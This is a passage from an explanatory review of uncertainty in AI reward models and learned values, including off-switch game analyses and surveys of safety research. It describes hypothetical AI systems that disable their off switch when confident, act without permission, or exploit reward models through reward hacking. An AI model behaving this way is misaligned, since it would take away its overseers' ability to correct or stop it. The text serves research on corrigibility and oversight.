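The members' predictions differ most for C and D, so infomax selects that pair, although both members score C and D low. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because each is the reply that one member scores highest. A person's answer about A and B can change which reply the system would give.

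The researchers measured performance by how often the simulated labeller preferred the highest-scoring of 100 replies to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to match what the passive method achieved with 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked the ensemble's uncertainty by scoring its joint predictions of several choices. A single reward model predicted individual choices about as well as the ensemble but was much worse at joint predictions, as the example of Ann and Ben's coins suggests.

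Theoretical work has since studied how a policy in training should explore. Many of the methods use optimism, which treats an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows, so that the system tries it and learns. Developers use the opposite approach, pessimism, to guard against overrated replies. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a new way to choose which replies to compare and proves that its regret, the total reward lost while learning, grows at most polynomially with the parameters of the problem.

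*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended the DeepMind group's experiments to a policy in training. The group updated both a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. The policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the group selected the pair for which the predicted preference varied most across a 100-member ensemble. For a prompt that asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

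With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. The error bars explain only part of the reduction, because ordinary RLHF collected every comparison from the original policy instead of from the improving one. Asghari and colleagues also tested frequent updates with randomly chosen pairs. This was still much better than ordinary RLHF, and using uncertainty to choose the pairs improved it further. Their projection that a million comparisons would match ordinary RLHF trained on a billion extends a fitted curve well beyond the data.

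Their selection rule is essentially infomax, which had performed poorly in the long run in 2024. The results may differ because their policy itself improves, so it writes fewer bad replies and infomax wastes fewer questions on them.

Both DeepMind experiments used the same simulated labeller for training and evaluation, and its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model also assumes. The experiments therefore show savings in learning that labeller's preferences, but not whether uncertainty would help to discover that people's feedback had been misread.

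### Learning to score and learning to write

The most informative comparison for a reward model may be a poor training example for a policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected replies to each prompt from 30 language models and used an AI judge to label the chosen pairs. They trained reward models on the resulting data and separately fine-tuned chatbots by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model. These are the gains over the starting model on the prompts of UltraFeedback:

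| How the pair was chosen | Chatbot, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One member's favourite and another's least favourite | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large model's reply and small model's reply | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling produced worse chatbots than random choice. Double Thompson sampling tends to pair two strong replies, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from. The two methods that picked pairs with a large gap between the replies did much better, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs produced better chatbots than training on 60,000 random pairs.

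But most of the chatbots' improvement may not come from using uncertainty. The last method in the table always ranks the reply of a 32-billion-parameter model above that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It uses no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it had the highest chatbot score. It did badly at training reward models and with two alternatives to DPO, so the uncertainty-based methods seem safer across different uses.

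Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection gave no consistent advantage over random pairs when they trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Their method picked prompts for which the policy's replies varied widely, then picked the pairs of replies with the largest implied difference in reward. Neither step measures a reward model's epistemic uncertainty, so the experiment is evidence against those two rules more than against using epistemic uncertainty to select pairs.

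Selection did help stabilise one weak model, Gemma-2B. When the researchers used random pairs to train it to be harmless, its score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average with one judge and 12 with another, because some runs collapsed. The score barely changed when they used selected pairs.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Some comparisons may need a better judge than the reward model, such as a large language model that reasons before it decides. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 78.9% of the time on a difficult set of comparisons in which style can mislead, while a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time. These judges are too slow to assess every reply in a training run, so Xu and colleagues use one only when the reward model's epistemic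 uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

Their reward model reads both replies together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the problem of an arbitrary zero point. It uses the SNGP method described earlier and divides the predicted difference g by an uncertainty factor:

u = √(1 + λv)

Here v is the epistemic variance and λ is a constant. If g is 2 and u is 1, the predicted preference is 88%. If u rises to 2, the prediction falls to 73%, and the system may call the judge. A near-tie with a small u doesn't trigger a call. Xu and colleagues reason that a stronger judge can do little to resolve real disagreement between people, but may be more accurate than the reward model on an unfamiliar pair.

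In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, the reward model got 800 right, including 500 of the 680 it was unconfident about. If a judge is right 90% of the time, sending it those 680 pairs gives 912 correct answers in total, compared with 868 if it gets 680 random pairs. Xu and colleagues similarly found that sending the judge uncertain pairs beat sending it random ones with the same number of calls to the judge, both on reward benchmarks and in policy training.

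This benefit shrinks if the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward model. If it repeats 120 of the 180 errors among the unconfident pairs and makes no new ones, the total is only 860. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a more expensive judge would mostly have repeated the errors of a cheap one called Jev, so replacing Jev's confident verdicts with the expensive judge's would seldom have improved them. With the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, combining the two judges could match the expensive one at 10% to 100% of its cost, depending on the dataset. But when the researchers chose the combination on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, it was slightly less accurate than the expensive judge on eight of nine datasets. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which sends Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-6, points out that a second judge's ability to correct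 errors is useful only if some available signal identifies those errors.

*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses several labels for each input to separate disagreement from ignorance. It assumes that the stronger judge is better in every case, which may be true for arithmetic but is harder to justify for judgments about tact.

Developers should also check how much the uncertainty estimate improves on simpler rules. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not comparing their signals with what can be learned from the question alone. If every question about medicine is hard, a rule that sends all medical questions to the judge might work as well as one based on the uncertainty estimate.

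### The off-switch game

In all these methods, developers decide in advance when the system will ask. A system that can act in the world might instead decide for itself whether to ask before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examined when a system designed to do what is best for a person would let her switch it off.

A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise value for her but doesn't know U. Suppose it believes that U is normally distributed with positive mean m and standard deviation s.

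Acting at once is worth m on average. If the person knows U and chooses correctly, she allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. To calculate this, write U as m + sZ, where Z has a standard normal distribution. The action is good when Z is above −m/s, which has probability Φ(m/s). The average of Z, counting only those cases, is φ(m/s), so:

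value of waiting = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. With m = 1 and s = 2, the formula gives 0.69 + 0.70, or about 1.40, so the robot expects to gain 0.40 by waiting. The gain falls rapidly as the robot becomes more certain:

| s | Believed chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
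| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001 |

If the person is perfectly informed and rational, the gain never becomes negative, because she will stop the robot only when stopping is better. But if waiting reduces the payoff by even 0.01, perhaps because the person takes time to answer, the robot will act without asking once s has fallen to 0.5.

The result also depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about U. If a random event such as lightning might switch the robot off, waiting would only risk losing a good action. Because her decision is evidence, the robot can't replace its uncertainty with an average reward, which it could do if it had nothing more to learn.

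### People who make mistakes

The robot has less reason to wait if the person sometimes chooses wrongly. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the action is worth. If G is the gain from waiting for a perfect person, the robot should wait only if:

e < G / (m + 2G)

With m = 1 and s = 2, the robot should tolerate an error rate of up to 22%. With s = 0.5, even an error rate of 0.5% is too high. A robot that has learned a lot about someone may therefore stop deferring to her even if she almost never makes a mistake.

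Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

With β = 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and one worth −3 about 5% of the time. They proved that the gain from waiting is then:

s² × (average slope of her decision curve) − |m| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

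The slope measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. A person who decides at random has a slope of zero, which leaves only the loss. In their example of a justified refusal to defer, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief about the action's value and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, since even the robot with s = 2 acts alone if the person's error rate is above 22%.

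Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but also made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure. The case for deference depends on well-calibrated error bars, and those that are too narrow make a system harder to correct.

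### A wrong prior and hidden facts

A robot can be confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose it misread earlier feedback and believes an action is worth 1 with s = 0.2, when the action is really worth −5. It also believes that people press the off switch by mistake 1% of the time. When a person presses the switch, the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful rises from about 3 in 10 million to only about 1 in 35,000. The robot concludes that the press was a mistake, and it would rather disable the switch than obey.

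Ryan Carey constructed cases of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general model behind the off-switch game, a person and a machine pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. Carey showed that a programmer's mistake in the set of possible rewards can remove the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. In the example above, four or five independent presses would change the robot's decision, but no number of presses would be enough if the programmer had left out every reward under which the action is harmful. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component.

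Even with correct beliefs and a perfectly rational person, deference can fail if each side knows things that the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues studied this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). For example, an assistant might propose to delete some old files. It knows whether a backup exists, and the user knows whether she still needs the files. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and deletion has these values:

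| | User doesn't need the files | User needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 4 | 2 |
| No backup | 4 | −5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user who needs the files will refuse, because deletion would be worth −1.5 to her on average. The average result is then 2. The assistant can raise this to 2.5 by asking only when there is no backup and deleting without permission when there is one. If it asked when there was a backup, she would veto a safe deletion because she can't see that it is safe.

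Telling her about the backup would solve the problem here. But Garber and colleagues found that adding a limited channel of communication can make the best policy less deferential, even though it never lowers the value the two can achieve together. Someone observing only the assistant's behavior also couldn't tell whether it knows a backup exists or wrongly believes one does.

### Fully updated deference

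Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised a more general objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. A system defers because it expects to learn from the person. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get about what people want, it may still be uncertain, but it no longer expects their decisions to help. It will then do whatever has the highest expected value across the remaining possibilities and resist anyone who tries to stop it.

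The formula for waiting can be adapted to show this. Suppose the robot's uncertainty has two independent parts. The person can resolve one part, with standard deviation k, but neither of them can resolve the other. Her decision depends only on what she knows, so the gain from waiting depends on k instead of s:

gain = k φ(m/k) − m (1 − Φ(m/k))

If the total standard deviation is 2 but k is only 0.2, the gain is again 0.00000001. The robot assigns a 31% probability to the action being harmful, yet it would gain almost nothing by asking. Wide error bars lead to deference only if the person has information that the system lacks. A labeller who can't tell honest replies from those that merely seem honest would not help here.

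A capable system could also reduce k without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. They wrote that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

One reply is that a system with accurate beliefs should stop deferring at that point, since the person would gain nothing by interrupting it. This is correct within the model, but people can use it as a safeguard only if they already know that the beliefs are accurate. Carey's examples show what happens if they aren't, and Demski's objection about missing hypotheses also applies.

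A second reply is that people keep learning and changing their minds, so k may never reach zero and the system would keep some incentive to ask. That incentive could still be smaller than the loss from waiting or the harm from human error, as it is when k is 0.5 and the penalty for a question is 0.01.

Others would protect the off switch without relying on uncertainty about the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command to the game and treats it as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. The machine should obey the command, neither block it nor cause it, and otherwise continue its work. The machine then doesn't have to conclude that its plan is bad before it stops, but someone still has to build the command's priority into the system correctly.

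### Assistance games at a larger scale

Games in which a machine helps a person without knowing her goal are now usually called assistance games. For years, researchers could solve them only in very simple settings, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. *AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to building structures in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

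AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. The AssistanceZero network also predicts what the person will do next and how much reward an action will bring. If someone starts to build a wall, the assistant can place blocks that suit most of the buildings she might have in mind, and leave the ambiguous parts until her moves reveal more about what she wants. AssistanceZero outperformed assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning, and it reduced the number of actions human players needed to finish a building.

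This is a good answer to the complaint that assistance games are too complex to use. It is much weaker evidence about deference, because the experiment measured the assistant's helpfulness. Players can also easily notice and remove a misplaced block, so they know far more than the assistant about whether an action was right. The assistant may know more than the person when the action involves a convincing falsehood or a long technical plan.

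### Vetoes from plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail that estimates the probability of harm under many hypotheses about the world. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives too high a probability. This rule doesn't depend on whether the system estimates any benefit from asking.

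Suppose the highest acceptable chance of harm is 5%. An action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 99%, and a 90% chance under another with a posterior probability of 1%. The weighted average is about 1%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, while the cautious guardrail, which uses the worst case, would block it. Inverse Reward Design used similar worst-case reasoning to keep a robot away from lava, but Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound on the true probability of harm.

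For example, suppose the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 10%. Its posterior can fall to 0.5% only if the prior-weighted average of all the hypotheses gives the data 20 times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. By a standard result in probability theory, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20. A guardrail that keeps every hypothesis with a posterior above 0.5% therefore has at least a 95% chance of never discarding the true one. As long as it keeps the true hypothesis, the highest estimate of harm among the hypotheses it keeps is at least the true probability of harm.

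The guarantee can require blocking many actions. Up to 200 hypotheses could exceed the threshold of 0.5%, and any one of them could block an action. In a realistic model of the world, the true hypothesis might have a prior of one in a billion. The threshold would then have to be one in 20 billion, and the guardrail might block almost everything until it had a lot of evidence. The guarantee does not hold if the true hypothesis has a prior of zero.

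The rule also needs a definition of harm, which may be easier to write than a complete account of what people want. But a definition learned from labellers could contain the same errors as a reward model.

Bengio and colleagues presented the bounds as a theoretical step and listed open problems, including how to turn them into practical guardrails. A neural network can only approximate the posterior, and its errors could remove the hypothesis that would have blocked a harmful action. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. It could send blocked actions to a person for review, but the review would add information only if the person knew something about the hypothesis that triggered the block.

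## How neglected the subject is, and why

Most of the methods described so far estimate the uncertainty of a reward model's score. Steiner's correction to his own survey suggests that alignment researchers may overlook the learned representation on which that score is based, but one person's omission is weak evidence. The claim of neglect is also ambiguous because it could refer to the uncertainty of reward scores, of learned representations, or of what people's feedback means, and the evidence differs for each.

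### Reward scores

Work on the uncertainty of reward scores is plentiful, and most of it is recent. In its review of earlier research, *RewardUQ* cites 25 works on the subject, 21 of them dated 2024 or 2025. It sorts them by method:

| Method | Works |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of full reward models | 6 |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | 5 |
| Ensemble of small heads on one language model | 5 |
| Dropout | 2 |
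| Laplace approximation, as in the Bayesian last layer | 3 |
| Head that outputs a mean and a variance | 4 |
| Gap between two scores | 2 |

Some works appear in more than one row, and two appear in none because *RewardUQ* cites them only for how they use the estimates.

Comparisons between methods are much rarer. According to *RewardUQ*, most of these studies choose one method and apply it directly, for example to penalise uncertain replies. A 2024 study compared several ensemble designs, but it measured only how well they worked in the application, not whether their error bars were accurate. The *RewardUQ* team had built a tool for such comparisons, so it had a reason to stress how rare they are.

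Some newer work compares methods during policy training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) introduces a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores and tests it against four others. With two of these, the policy's performance dropped after about 600 training steps. The other two extended useful training to about 900 steps but improved the policy little. The paper reports that its own model limited reward hacking more effectively.

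Eleven of the 25 works use ensembles of full models or adapters, so each member has its own embedding. The spread of the members' scores therefore includes some uncertainty about the embedding, but a single number for the spread doesn't show how much. Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to separating this uncertainty from the rest, by comparing reward models from the same pretraining run with reward models from different runs.

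### Representations

A search of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 gives a rough idea of how much work deals with the representation directly. The query was "uncertainty of the latent embedding in reward models, out-of-distribution detection in reward model representation space to detect reward hacking", limited to papers from 2025 onwards. It returned four papers. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* is about the score, and the other three use representations to detect reward hacking.

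The most relevant is *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). Its reward model has an information bottleneck, a layer trained to keep the details of a reply that help to predict people's preferences and discard the rest. The paper measures how unusual a reply's embedding z is by its Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings of ordinary replies:

distance = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

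Here μ is the average of the ordinary embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose an embedding has two numbers that are uncorrelated among ordinary replies, with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A reply at (2, 0) has a distance of 2, while a reply at (0, 1) has a distance of 10, because ordinary replies vary little in the second number. Replies that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers, so the paper uses the distance to detect reward hacking and to discourage it during training.

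This is effectively an uncertainty estimate computed from the embedding, though it isn't called one. But it measures only whether a reply looks unfamiliar. If labellers never notice invented facts, information about whether a fact is invented doesn't help predict their choices, so the bottleneck is likely to discard it.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trains a small network to turn records of AI agents' actions into embeddings, then fits a linear probe to detect cheating. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the probe caught 83% of the cheating ones. A language model judge caught 71% from the same information. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) finds a direction for reward hacking by subtracting the average activations of one group of examples from those of another. Directions extracted from coding tasks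 also helped reduce reward hacking in ordinary language tasks, which is some evidence about where they are valid. Both papers show that a direction can be useful, which is a separate question from how much it would change if someone drew new examples or retrained the network.

One query can't show that nobody has studied that question for values, because papers on probes, concept vectors or embeddings of moral judgements would use other words, and each topic would need its own search. At least two groups have applied representation-level uncertainty to reward models. Xu and colleagues used SNGP, which depends on distances between embeddings, to decide when to call a stronger judge. Yu, Wu and Block penalised replies whose activations inside the reward model were hard to predict. Like the Mahalanobis distance, both methods mainly detect unfamiliar replies.

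There is more direct evidence of a gap for single concepts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published research questions for the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. One question, in UK AISI's *Interpretability*, is whether ensembles of detectors could catch lies better than a single probe. AISI lists it among those for which it knows of no earlier work. In 2023, Steiner had asked for tests of ensembles that probe the same feature. AISI's question is about accuracy, but an ensemble that answered it would also show how much its detectors disagree.

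The same page lists a problem that researchers have already started to study, which is whether a probe that seems to detect a model's beliefs actually detects what the model thinks its user believes. This is uncertainty about what a direction represents, although the institute doesn't describe it in those terms.

### The meaning of feedback

Many researchers study the gap between what people choose and what they want. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*, a page that sorts research agendas by the problem they address, lists 24 agendas under "Value is fragile and hard to specify" and only 6 under the difficulty of building systems that accept correction.

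Relatively little research seems to keep several interpretations of the feedback and give each a probability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists five outputs from that year on assistance games and two on Bengio's Scientist AI, compared with 44 on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Non-probabilistic work on human error is also common. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* is about how developers can reduce the systematic errors that judges' biases, limited attention and moral blind spots introduce into training. Reducing these errors would help, but a system would still need to represent the ones that remain.

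### Reviews, funding and laboratories

The yearly review has no agenda for the uncertainty of learned values. Its compilers say they processed every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post, but spent only about two hours on each entry. Relevant papers could be under "RL safety", which has 11 outputs and covers reward learning, or under methods for training existing models. The counts are also approximate. A commenter from one research group complained that the review had listed its work under titles that didn't exist.

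*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises 17 technical safeguards, from data curation to watermarks, none of which is an uncertainty estimate for reward models. The report does describe people's approval as a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, and warns that optimising for it too strongly can make models deceptive or sycophantic. Because the report is for policymakers, it may have left out a statistical technique as too specialised.

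The Alignment Project's funders had a more direct influence on what researchers study. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* distinguishes errors in the labels, which come from the limits of human judgement, from errors in how a reward model generalises. It asks for probes that reveal when a reward model disagrees with held-out evaluations, and for contests in which one team builds a flawed reward model and another tries to find the flaw. It doesn't ask for error bars, though a probe that predicted a reward model's mistakes would serve much the same purpose.

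The call does include a research area on uncertainty, UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*. One of its topics is how to estimate the probability of harmful behaviour that is too rare to find by random sampling. If a model misbehaves once in a million replies, a test of 10,000 replies has about a 1% chance of catching it. Another topic is Scientist AI, which would state its beliefs as probabilities instead of predicting what a person would say. Neither topic covers how accurate a reward score or an embedding is.

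UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications and chose 60, with total funding of £27 million. The announcement describes three of the projects, including Scientist AI and one at Stanford that is developing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If the method worked for large models, developers might be able to calculate how much a learned representation depends on chance in training, instead of estimating it by training several models, as they do now. The project's stated aim is to make training more predictable, so a search for "uncertainty" could easily miss it. Applications have closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

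These documents don't show what companies do internally. Bengio and colleagues say developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. Companies do publish some measurements, such as how often attackers succeed in hijacking a new model with hidden instructions. OpenAI's accounts of the flattering GPT-4o update and the goblins also describe which reward signals went wrong. For the goblins, OpenAI reported how often the signal favoured the creature words, which measures the signal's bias rather than its uncertainty.

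System cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's tests and safeguards, would be a natural place to report how uncertain their reward models are. A company could report how well its reward model's probabilities matched people's choices on topics left out of training, and how much the reward model's error bars widened while the policy trained against it. The system cards of 2026 still need to be checked for such measurements. A company may have made these measurements without including them in its card.

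### Possible explanations

Full ensembles of reward models are expensive, which partly explains the pattern, but cost can't explain why so few people put error bars on probes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* estimates that its probe costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run as the language model judge. A hundred copies, each with its own embedding, would cost about 1% as much as the judge, or 10% on the least favourable estimate. Resampling the examples and refitting the probe would cost even less, because the embedding stays the same.

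The lack of correct answers for human values is a better explanation, though reward scores have the same problem and still attract plenty of research. Researchers can compare a score with a convenient substitute for the truth, such as people's choices or a gold model, and publish the result. Before they can check an embedding, they have to decide which distinctions it should preserve.

The URL benchmark avoided that decision because its photographs already had class labels. Researchers could therefore test new methods on birds and cars without collecting labels for honesty or tact. This probably slowed the move to language, but it isn't a technical barrier. Lim and colleagues have since worked on text embeddings, and the proposed test with held-out preferences could use existing data.

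Demand for error bars on concepts may also have been low. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have so far made little use of interpretability in their products. A company that doesn't use a probe to make decisions has no practical reason to ask how reliable it is. This would change if probes became a common source of training rewards, as they were in Goodfire's experiment.

Some attention has moved to rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and to written principles. The yearly review lists 11 outputs on model specifications and constitutions, more than twice as many as on assistance games. A checkable reward needs no learned score, but UK AISI notes that developers still use reward models for open-ended questions whose answers can't be verified. Written principles also leave much of the problem in place, because a rule such as "be honest but kind"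 doesn't settle which reply about the friend's novel is better. A person or a model still has to judge, and may judge wrongly. This shift also doesn't explain the neglect well, because the number of papers on reward uncertainty grew in the same years.

Developers may also prefer to fix failures one at a time. UK AISI describes developers responding to cheating on coding tasks by repairing the environments that allowed it, and suspects that this leaves the cheats that are harder to catch. Each repair produces a visible improvement. The benefits of an uncertainty estimate are harder to demonstrate because it is most valuable for failures that nobody has found yet.

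### The case that the subject isn't neglected

Much of the relevant work has other names. Researchers may describe it as detecting outliers, reward hacking or lies, or as making a reward model generalise. Someone who searched only for "uncertainty of representations" might never find the work on information bottlenecks, for example. If these methods detect the failures that matter, it matters little that nobody calls their outputs error bars.

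This objection is strongest for unfamiliar replies, where several methods already use the reward model's own representation, and weaker for familiar-looking replies that the embedding places in the wrong group. Catching those requires checking the embedding against distinctions that people care about. The closest existing test, the URL benchmark, does this for image classes.

Another objection is that the subject deserves its low priority because better data and reward models do more good. *RewardUQ* found that a model's size and starting point matter more than the choice of uncertainty method, which supports this view. However, its ranking score also rewards accuracy, so a better base model can score higher without better error bars. *RewardUQ* also didn't test whether a developer with a fixed budget would get a better policy by adding error bars or by buying more comparisons.

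The right remedy probably depends on the error. If a reward model overrates long replies because it has seen few of them, more comparisons that include long replies would fix the problem, and error bars would mainly help developers notice the shortage. If labellers can't recognise invented facts, better data would have to come from fact-checkers, and developers would first need some reason to suspect that the labellers were wrong.
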